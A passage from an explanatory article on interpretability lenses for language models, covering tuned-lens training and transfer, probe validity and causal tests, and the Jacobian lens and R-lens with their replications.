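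Training for 250 steps may not be enough. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses on GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps and found that the divergence at step 250 was 12% to 35% above its final value. But they used a different optimizer, and their learning rate was still high at step 250, whereas the original schedule reduces it to zero by then. Their result therefore probably overstates how much a 250-step lens would improve with more training.

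The choice of training text may also matter. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried another corpus and saw negligible differences, but they didn't study this systematically. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains translators specifically on Indian languages, arguing that existing applications centre on English.

### Lower perplexity and lower bias

Belrose and colleagues scored the lenses by perplexity, which measures how well a distribution $q$ predicts the actual next tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of a text:

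$$\text{Perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

A predictor that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The team evaluated each model on 16.4 million tokens that it had not used to train the lenses.

On the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, an EleutherAI model with 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between models. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens whether or not the lens included the model's last layer, so the translators provide an improvement that keeping the last layer does not. The tuned lens also gave readable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, on the excerpt where the logit lens gave none.

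Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because training starts from the logit lens and minimizes the distance to the model's output. The experiment shows that an affine map is enough for a large improvement that carries over to new text. A model that encoded its intermediate predictions in a highly non-linear way would not have produced this result.

The tuned lens also had a much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the training objective explains why. With $\bar q_l(v)$ and $\bar p(v)$ as the lens's and the model's average probabilities, as before, and $w_v$ as the unembedding vector of token $v$, and without normalization and weight decay, the gradient of the loss with respect to $b_l$ is

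$$\sum_v \big(\bar q_l(v) - \bar p(v)\big)\, w_v$$

Training pushes this sum towards zero. If the lens gives "the" too little probability on average, the sum points away from the vector for "the", and the next training step moves $b_l$ towards that vector. The averages needn't match exactly for every token, because $b_l$ has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. But at this optimum, shifting the state can't reduce the average error any further.

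The correction doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts from a set of yes/no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The check was exploratory and used a single training run.

### Using a translator on another layer or model

If hidden states drift gradually, a translator for one layer should work fairly well on its neighbours and worse on distant layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying the translator for layer $l$ to the states of layer $l'$. They measured the transfer penalty, which is the increase in cross-entropy (the logarithm of the perplexity) compared with using the translator on its own layer. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers.

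Layer pairs with more similar covariances also tended to have lower penalties. The Spearman correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the most similar pair had the lowest penalty, the second most similar had the second lowest, and so on. This is better evidence for drift than the covariances alone, because it connects them to whether a decoder still works. It isn't conclusive, because anything that changes steadily with depth would produce a similar correlation. A later layer may also hold more information about the next token, which would lower the penalty and partly hide a mismatch in directions.

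Unlike the covariance similarities, the penalties change when the training and test layers are swapped. A translator trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions does worse on layers without them than a translator trained on layers without them does on layers that have them. One plausible reason is that the first translator comes to rely on the outliers.

Translators also transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it. The team tested this on Meta's LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the trained lens's. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Both did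 much better than the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues infer that fine-tuning barely affects the representations that the tuned lens uses. If so, one could train a lens once and use it to monitor changes during later training. They tested only one pair of models, so the result may not extend to fine-tuning that changes a model more heavily.

### Newer and larger models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses on two models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and on several older models. Balcells and colleagues tested six models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4, both from 2026, but those lenses were trained to match the true probabilities.

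Lopardo and colleagues studied how decoding is affected when a model shares one table between embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. They measured the divergence that remains after a tuned lens is trained. In two versions of OLMo-1B, early states were harder to decode with a shared table, even though such states start out in the output's directions. At the input layer, the remaining divergence was about 9.2 bits with a shared table and 7.0 bits with separate ones, and the gap narrowed only gradually over the early layers. The two versions also differed somewhat in their training data. A pair of Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, but the one with the shared table is also smaller.

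Size is a bigger obstacle than age. A translator's matrix grows with the square of the state's width, and larger models have more layers as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by restricting the matrix to

$$A_l = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, U_l V_l$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, $V_l$ compresses the state to $r$ numbers and $U_l$ expands them again. With $r = 64$ and one translator per layer, the totals are:

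| Model | State width | Layers | Full matrices | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12 | 7.1 million | 1.2 million |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 537 million | 17 million |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 80 | 5.4 billion | 85 million |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 16,384 | 126 | 33.8 billion | 266 million |

Training the lenses also takes a lot of memory, because the KL loss needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position and for every lens. To reduce this, the team computes the loss exactly for the model's most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a random sample. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, they trained 482 lenses, which decode attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. This took about 360 machine-hours across 24 machines with four Nvidia A100 processors each. On the 405-billion-parameter model, they ran only eight training steps, enough to show that the training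 runs but not to produce a usable lens.

### How much depends on the translator

The low-rank experiments also show that the training objective only loosely determines a translator. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the unrestricted translators don't end up close to rank 64, since the best rank-64 approximation keeps only 59% of the squared size of the learned part of the matrix. Cutting a finished matrix down to rank 64 raised the final layer's divergence by 54%, whereas a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one. Very different matrices can therefore give almost equally good predictions, because they only have to agree on states that the model produces. It would be a mistake to treat a trained $A_l$ as the true change of directions between two layers.

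The top token also varies with the form of the translator. At rank 384, the restricted form has as many matrix parameters as the unrestricted one, and its average divergence was nearly the same (0.539 against 0.543). But the two lenses agreed on the top token at only 79% of positions, averaged over the layers. A rank-64 lens agreed with the unrestricted lens at 89% of positions in the last layer but only 57% in the first. A single top token from an early layer may therefore depend as much on the translator as on the model.

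Measures that average over many cases are more stable. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) varied the rank of affine lenses on small transformers and measured how many bits of a stored fact each lens could read. Rank mainly affected how much was readable early on. In 11-layer models, restricting the rank to 16, 32 or 64 shifted the depth at which the lens reached 95% of its final value by at most 0.23 layers.

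A translator of any rank is still an affine map applied to one position at a time, so it can't add information that attention hasn't yet moved to that position or carry out a non-linear computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores attention heads by how much they contribute to the answer's logit, gives the example of a head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. That head gets a low score with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, even if the model can't answer correctly without it.

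## Testing whether the model uses what the tuned lens reads

A translator is a trained probe, and like any probe it may have learned to compute the answer itself, or it may rely on information in the hidden state that the model never uses. The lens could then predict the output well and still misrepresent how the model arrives at it. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 built a rich catalogue of the information in hidden states. They caution that researchers still have to consider carefully what the presence of that information implies.

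### Two ways a probe can mislead

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. They introduced control tasks to separate the two. For parts of speech, the control task gives each distinct word a random label and uses the same label every time the word appears. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

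Random labels don't perfectly isolate the probe's own ability to learn a task, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that got 74% of random labels right, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap, called selectivity, ranked the method worst among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a hidden state can't encode a random task. If the state preserves the word's identity, a probe can easily look up the word's label, even an arbitrary one.

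More recent control tasks test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will correct a wrong answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

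A control task can't detect the other problem, information that is really in the state but that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that ordinary linear regression is prone to it. If the directions in a hidden state are uncorrelated with each other, the probe's weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without the penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that hardly varies. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights are 0.2 and 0.001.

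The team tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They took the layer-8 state for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's. With the unpenalized probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalized probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction optimized for its effect on the output. However, the penalized probe decoded birth years less accurately than the unpenalized one on the data used for fitting.

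Testing on new data revealed the problem with the unpenalized probe in Llama, but not in a small transformer trained on a hidden Markov process. There, the unpenalized probe had less than a tenth of the penalized probe's error on held-out sequences, but intervening along its directions had almost no effect. A linear probe can therefore be accurate on new data while reading something the model doesn't use.

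### What training on the model's output leaves open

The tuned lens avoids part of this problem because Belrose and colleagues train it on the model's own output and because an affine map is limited in what it can compute. Emneby and colleagues studied regression probes for continuous quantities, so their results don't show that the tuned lens has the same fault, but they do show that using a linear map isn't enough to prevent it.

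Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the part of the objection that remains, which is that a lens may rely on directions that merely predict what information later layers will add.

Suppose an early state at the last position encodes that the text is a French travel guide, and a later attention head fetches the name of the country from an earlier sentence. French travel guides in the training text are often about France, so the translator learns to raise the probability of "Paris" whenever the state encodes that type of text. The model's answer depends only on the country. In a French guide to Italy, the lens would read "Paris" from the early state, but the model would output "Rome".

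Such a lens could have a low KL divergence from the final output on ordinary text, because the two cues usually agree. An experimenter can check for this by erasing the travel-guide direction from the hidden state, which would change the lens's prediction but not the model's.

### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues use causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most affect the lens's output and then tests whether they also affect the model's output.

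To erase a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), the method sets the state's component along it to the average over a dataset. With $\bar h$ as the average hidden state, the erased state is

$$r(h, v) = h + \langle \bar h - h,\ v \rangle\, v$$

Setting the component to zero, rather than to its average, can create states that never occur. If the component always lies between 9.9 and 10.1, it carries almost no information about the text, though the output step may rely on its being large. Zeroing it would move the state by about 10 and could ruin the prediction, making the direction look important. Setting it to an average of 10 would move the state by at most 0.1.

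The influence of $v$ on the tuned lens, written $f$, is the average divergence that the erasure causes:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

An optimizer searches for the direction $v_1$ with the largest influence, then for the most influential direction $v_2$ at right angles to $v_1$, then for $v_3$ at right angles to both, and so on. Each influence should be no larger than the one before, since each search has fewer directions to choose from. But the optimizer sometimes misses the best direction, so the team sorted the list by influence at the end. They measured influence on one batch of 131,072 tokens. Starting the searches from the translator's singular vectors made them faster.

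To measure a direction's influence on the model as well as on the lens, the team saved the model's hidden states at the same layer, erased that direction at every position and ran the remaining layers. The direction's influence on the model is the average divergence between the original and new outputs. Each direction then has two scores, and the travel-guide direction would score high for the lens and low for the model.

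At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction was influential in the lens but not in the model, which is good evidence that the lens isn't relying heavily on information the model doesn't use at this layer. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

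The agreement is harder to interpret because the lens reads a single position, while the team erased each direction at all positions, and attention can carry the effects forward from earlier ones. A direction could therefore affect the lens's output through what it encodes at "is" and the model's output through what it encodes at "France".

The scores also measure only the size of a change, so both influences could be large even if erasing a direction made the lens favour "Lyon" and the model favour "Rome".

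### Stimulus-response alignment

The second test therefore compares changes in the lens's output with changes in the model's output. An experimenter alters a hidden state and checks whether the tokens that become more likely in the lens's output also become more likely in the model's, and likewise for those that become less likely. Belrose and colleagues call the change in the lens's output the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response.

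For each token $i$, let $s_i$ be the change in the logarithm of its probability in the lens, and let $r_i$ be the change in the model. Each token's weight $w_i$ is the model's probability for it before the intervention, so that rare tokens count for little. After subtracting the weighted averages, $\tilde s_i = s_i - \sum_j w_j s_j$ and likewise for $r$, the alignment is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, \tilde s_i\, \tilde r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\, \tilde s_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\, \tilde r_i^2}}$$

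The paper derives this from Aitchison geometry, which treats probability distributions as vectors. In this form it is simply a weighted correlation between the two sets of log changes, from −1 to 1. Suppose an intervention has these effects:

| Token | Lens before | Lens after | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Lyon | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| the | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

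"Paris" loses half its probability in both the lens and the model, but the lost share goes to "Lyon" in the lens and to "the" in the model. The alignment is 0.58. If the model's lost 30 percentage points had also gone to "Lyon", each token's probability would have changed by the same factor as in the lens, and the alignment would be 1.

For the experiment on Pythia 160M, the team took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text chosen at random. This keeps the values within the range the model produces. They altered one position at a time, so positions weren't mixed as they were in the first test.

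Alignment was higher in later layers, as expected, because little computation remains there for the translator to approximate. The tuned lens was somewhat better aligned than the logit lens at every layer, but each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so the interventions were not identical.

The causal evidence is thus weakest in the early layers, where the trained correction matters most. Hidden states there are furthest from the directions the unembedding uses, so a readable word depends most on the translator. In GPT-2 Small, the top token in these layers also depended heavily on the translator's rank. The correlation of 0.89 comes from three quarters of the way through one fairly small model, so it gives little support for a word that a tuned lens shows at layer 3 of a much larger one.

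### Shared directions do not establish a decision

Both tests average over many texts, so neither validates the word that the lens shows for a particular prompt. Even if the lens relies on exactly the directions that the model uses, later layers may replace its top token. Calling that token the model's decision would require evidence that later layers normally preserve that answer in the output. Patching the hidden state into a run with a different answer is a more direct way to get this evidence, and researchers have done this for multiple-choice questions.

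A word's absence from the lens's output doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the researchers who introduced the Jacobian lens argue that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step. For "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the", a model might first work out "France" and then "euro". Training rewards the translator for raising the probability of "euro" as soon as the state makes it predictable, but not for raising that of "France", which is an unlikely next word. The lens may therefore not show "France" at any layer, even if the model depends on it.

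Causal basis extraction might not reveal this omission. A direction for "France" could pass the test by influencing both the lens and the model, even if the lens shows its effect only as a higher probability for "euro".

### A comparison on GPT-2 XL

Independent causal tests of the tuned lens are scarce. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), which trains similar lenses for individual attention heads, left causal basis extraction to future work. Li and Janson tested the tuned lens on the largest GPT-2 and compared it with their own alternative.

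The optimal constant attention (OCA) lens keeps the model's later MLPs and replaces the output of each later attention layer at the last position with a learned constant. Like the tuned lens, it lets in no new information from other positions, but it still passes the state through the model's own non-linear processing. The OCA lens came much closer to the model's output than the tuned lens did. Its prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer.

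Li and Janson then altered the hidden states and compared the effects on each lens with those on the model. They found that the original search for directions took a lot of compute and was unstable, so they computed approximate directions from the translator's matrix and the covariance of the hidden states. Across all layers, the OCA lens matched the model better in the size and direction of the changes. The advantage held for all five kinds of intervention, including random ones that didn't depend on the approximate directions.

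So an affine translator misses some of what the model does with a state, probably largely because it replaces the later MLPs. The OCA lens runs those MLPs, so it can show an answer before the model has retrieved it. For example, if a state contains "France" and a later MLP would retrieve "Paris" from it, the OCA lens can show "Paris" when it decodes that earlier state. This makes the lens more faithful to how the model will use the state but less informative about how far the computation has progressed.

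More recent causal work has chosen directions in other ways. In one experiment in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a direction for "cat" was added while a model processed a picture of a dog. The Jacobian lens's direction raised "cat" above "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases, compared with at most one for the unembedding's direction at the same strength.

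## The Jacobian lens, which reads a layer by its effect on later output

The Jacobian lens computes its maps from the model's derivatives instead of training them to match the model's output, as the tuned lens does. Each map is the average effect that a small change in a layer's hidden state has on the final hidden states, and it is applied to the hidden state that someone wants to read. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's commercial models.

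### Averaging the effect of a small change

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes in response to a small change in another. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and so does the final state, so describing how one affects the other takes a whole table of derivatives, a Jacobian matrix. In a model whose states have two numbers, it might be

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

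Adding 0.01 to the first number of the early state would then add 0.01 to the first number of the final state and 0.005 to the second.

Since attention carries information forward, a change at one position can also alter the final states at every later position. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of them:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

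Here $t$ is the position of the state at layer $l$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles pretraining data. A prompt of that length has 8,256 such pairs of positions, and in only 128 of them are the two positions the same. The lens can therefore pick up words that a state makes likelier much later in the text, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens decode each state as a prediction of the next token. (For Sonnet 4.5, the team took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.)

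The reading itself has the same form as before:

$$\text{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \text{Norm}[J_l h_l]\, W_U$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, then $J_l h_l = h_l$ and the formula reduces to the logit lens. So using the logit lens amounts to assuming that later layers pass on every change unaltered. This is a good approximation near the end of the network, where the two lenses nearly agree.

Computing $J_l$ takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the state, but a few prompts are enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens computed from only ten prompts beat both older lenses at finding intermediate concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that a trial with four prompts on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model than most in earlier lens studies, took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors. Once the matrix is computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

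### Why an average effect can differ from a prediction

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the", and one number $x$ in a middle layer encodes France. $x$ is 2 in texts that mention or imply France and 0 in all others. It contributes directly to the logit of "France", and a later MLP adds $4 \cdot \max(0,\, x - 1)$ to the logit of "euro". The final logits for this prompt are 2 for "France" and 4 for "euro", so the model answers "euro".

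There are several ways to summarize the later layers as a pair of multipliers for $x$. If one text in a hundred brings France to mind, they give these readings at $x = 2$:

| Method | Multipliers (France, euro) | Reading (France, euro) |
|---|---|---|
| Map trained to match the output | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Jacobian on this prompt alone | 1, 4 | 2, 8 |
| Jacobian averaged over 100 texts | 1, 0.04 | 2, 0.08 |

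The trained map puts "euro" first because "euro" always follows when $x$ is 2. The averaged Jacobian puts "France" first because small changes in $x$ don't affect the MLP's output in the other 99 texts.

The review attributes the difference to the size of the change. An infinitesimal nudge, it argues, leaves no room for the non-linear processing that happens in a particular context, such as one about basketball, so the lens reports what the state contains without adding associations. That can't fully explain the example, because the MLP is already active on the France prompt, and the Jacobian for that prompt alone puts "euro" even further ahead. Averaging over prompts removes it. Gurnee and colleagues also stress the averaging, which they use to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one context.

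Averaging has two drawbacks, however. If later layers turned "France" into "euro" in most texts, the average would include that step too. And because $J_l$ describes typical texts, a top-ranked word may have little effect on the output for a given prompt.

### Comparing the three lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question whose answer is "red" because the planet it refers to is Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color" in the earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but at relative depths below 58% it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onward, and "Mars" appeared at lower ranks in some of its readings. Someone using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model computed the color well before it identified the planet.

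To compare lenses, the team assembled six sets of prompts: two-step factual questions, prompts in other languages, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that evoke a concept without naming it. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was a single token and appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. A lens recovered the concept at $k$ if the concept ranked among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The team plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ ran from 1 to 100, a lens that always ranked the concept tenth would score 0.5.

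The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on the two-step questions and evoked concepts, and by a substantial margin on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on couplets and evoked concepts. In those two sets, the next token at the position being read was a newline or a period, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show anything else.

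The order reversed when the team measured each lens's KL divergence from the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens had the highest through most of the network. How well a lens matches the output is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds intermediate steps, and vice versa.

The comparison favours a method built to find words that the model could say but isn't about to. It also counts success at any layer, so it doesn't test whether a lens finds a concept at the right depth. The review reports that variants of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly on these tests, and attributes most of the gain to the later positions. That fits the review's example of "basketball" at "Jordan", since "basketball" may well come later in the sentence.

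Another experiment by the team supports the idea that the tuned lens skips steps because of its objective. The team built a template lens to read multi-token words, such as "photosynthesis", using average hidden states from just before each word. Like the tuned lens, the template lens relies on correlations with upcoming output and sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

The paper also reports that the tuned lens's learned matrix was nearly the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Removing the learned constant made the readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at those depths therefore came from the constant, which is the same for every input. The original training recipe favours matrices close to the identity, so a different training run might have produced a more useful one.

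### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer: the vector whose dot product with the hidden state gives that token's score, apart from normalization. These directions also make it possible to intervene. Gurnee and colleagues take the vectors for two tokens as the columns of a matrix $V$, find how much of each the state contains, and exchange the amounts:

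$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the best-fitting amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If a state contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 0.2 of the "ant" vector, the new state has 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for another animal along the lens's directions, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, with a random replacement from the same category each time. The model's top answer changed to the one that fits the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both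 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit lens's or the tuned lens's directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

The "ant" vector might already contain some of "6", so that the swap inserts the answer directly. In that case, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier. The review describes this evidence as persuasive, though in its replication the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

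The team tested whether the lens's directions affect the model's answer more than other directions for the same concept. For each unspoken concept, they computed a probe without the lens by subtracting the average state over all concepts from the average state over prompts that imply the concept. They then split the probe into a part that a few Jacobian-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When the team also held the lens's coordinates for the concept at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is stronger evidence than a readable word alone, because it tests what the state contains beyond the directions the lens can read.

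Only 76 of 192 swaps on countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, though doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens's readings. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match their tokens.

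A clearly readable word can be irrelevant to the task. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The contrast was almost complete, though the team tested only eight passages.

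### Noise, concepts, then the next token

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are relative depths in percent. In Sonnet 4.5, the readings fall into three ranges:

| Relative depth | Typical reading |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise |
| 38–92% | Concepts related to the text or task, often lasting over several tokens |
| Above 92% | The next token |

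The sampled layers are about four percentage points apart, so the boundaries can't be more exact than that. According to the paper, the sampling also makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and they are more gradual in some models.

Several measurements place the boundaries at similar depths. In about the first third of the layers, the vocabulary scores look close to random, and the top word at one position has almost no relation to the top words nearby. In the middle layers, a few words stand out and tend to persist from one position to the next. The lens's agreement with the model's next token rises slowly through these middle layers, then jumps in the last few.

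In one example, the team told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers, it showed "edly", which the model had to write next.

The middle range also has an internal order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of Opus 4.5's depth, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The team also changed each intermediate value without using the lens, by adding the difference between average states for two values. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71%, and changing 42 did so at around 79%. Most lens readings are never checked against interventions like these, but here the two methods agree on when each number matters.

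All the measurements that define the three ranges come from the lens, so the boundary at 38% could be an artifact of the method. To check the boundary another way, the team replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured how close the resulting states were to each country's. In early layers, the states reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38%, they lay near one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This suggests that something in the model changes around that depth. But the switch had been sharpening since about 21%, and the experiment can't rule out readable content in the earlier states.

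The paper likens the middle range to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory.

### The R-lens and the noisy early layers

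*R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that much of the noise in early layers comes from how the Jacobian lens computes derivatives. Backpropagation works backwards from the end of the network, so the estimate for an early layer passes through many more layers than the estimate for a late one, and errors can build up along the way. Its method leaves the model's own computation unchanged but modifies the backward pass using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs.

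One rule of the R-lens treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant. Another replaces the slope of each non-linear function in the MLPs with the ratio of its output to its input. For the common SiLU function, $x/(1 + e^{-x})$, the slope at $x = -2$ is about −0.09, meaning that a small increase in the input lowers the output, while the ratio is about 0.12. A further rule halves the derivatives where two branches of an MLP multiply each other, so that the product doesn't count twice. These rules give a steadier estimate of how much a state contributes to later ones, but the estimate no longer measures the effect of a small change.

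The change makes some concepts readable at much earlier layers. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens, but only at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. In the sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appears at the word "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000th place.

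*R-Lens* tested several open models on prompts like those in the Anthropic comparison. The smallest conventional model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) showed no improvement. All the others improved, and the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters, improved the most. The post also removed each intermediate concept's direction from the states for 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when the direction was removed from only the first half of the layers.

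The post concludes that it is "clearly false" that early layers have nothing for a lens to read, which seems right for some concepts. But most of its striking examples are close associations of the word at the position being read, such as Japan with sushi or Italy with Verona. They show that the model retrieves such facts early, but not whether early states also contain the answer to the question in the prompt.

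### Attempts to reproduce the results

*J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. With a lens fitted on 30 sequences, the method lost to the logit lens, even on the task that, according to the post, it should win in theory. Refitting on 150 sequences barely changed the results, and the Jacobian lens was still worse in all 11 layers. Its rank for the correct answer started at 11,184 and was still 405 at the ninth layer in the series. It reached single digits only at the end, where the logit lens was near-perfect.

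The small number of sequences probably didn't cause the poor results, since it made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. The poor ranks for the correct answer are also weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than they seem, because it was the worst of the three lenses at matching the output on Sonnet 4.5 too. But that wouldn't explain a loss on the kind of task the method was designed for. GPT-2 may be too small to have the representations that the lens is meant to detect, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how these depend on model size.

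Any reimplementation can also contain coding errors. *JLence*, which reproduces the method on a laptop for models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, checks for them by changing a state slightly and comparing the measured effect on the output with the calculated derivative. The two agree to within about 1–2%. This check can confirm that the matrix is correct, but not that its readings are meaningful.

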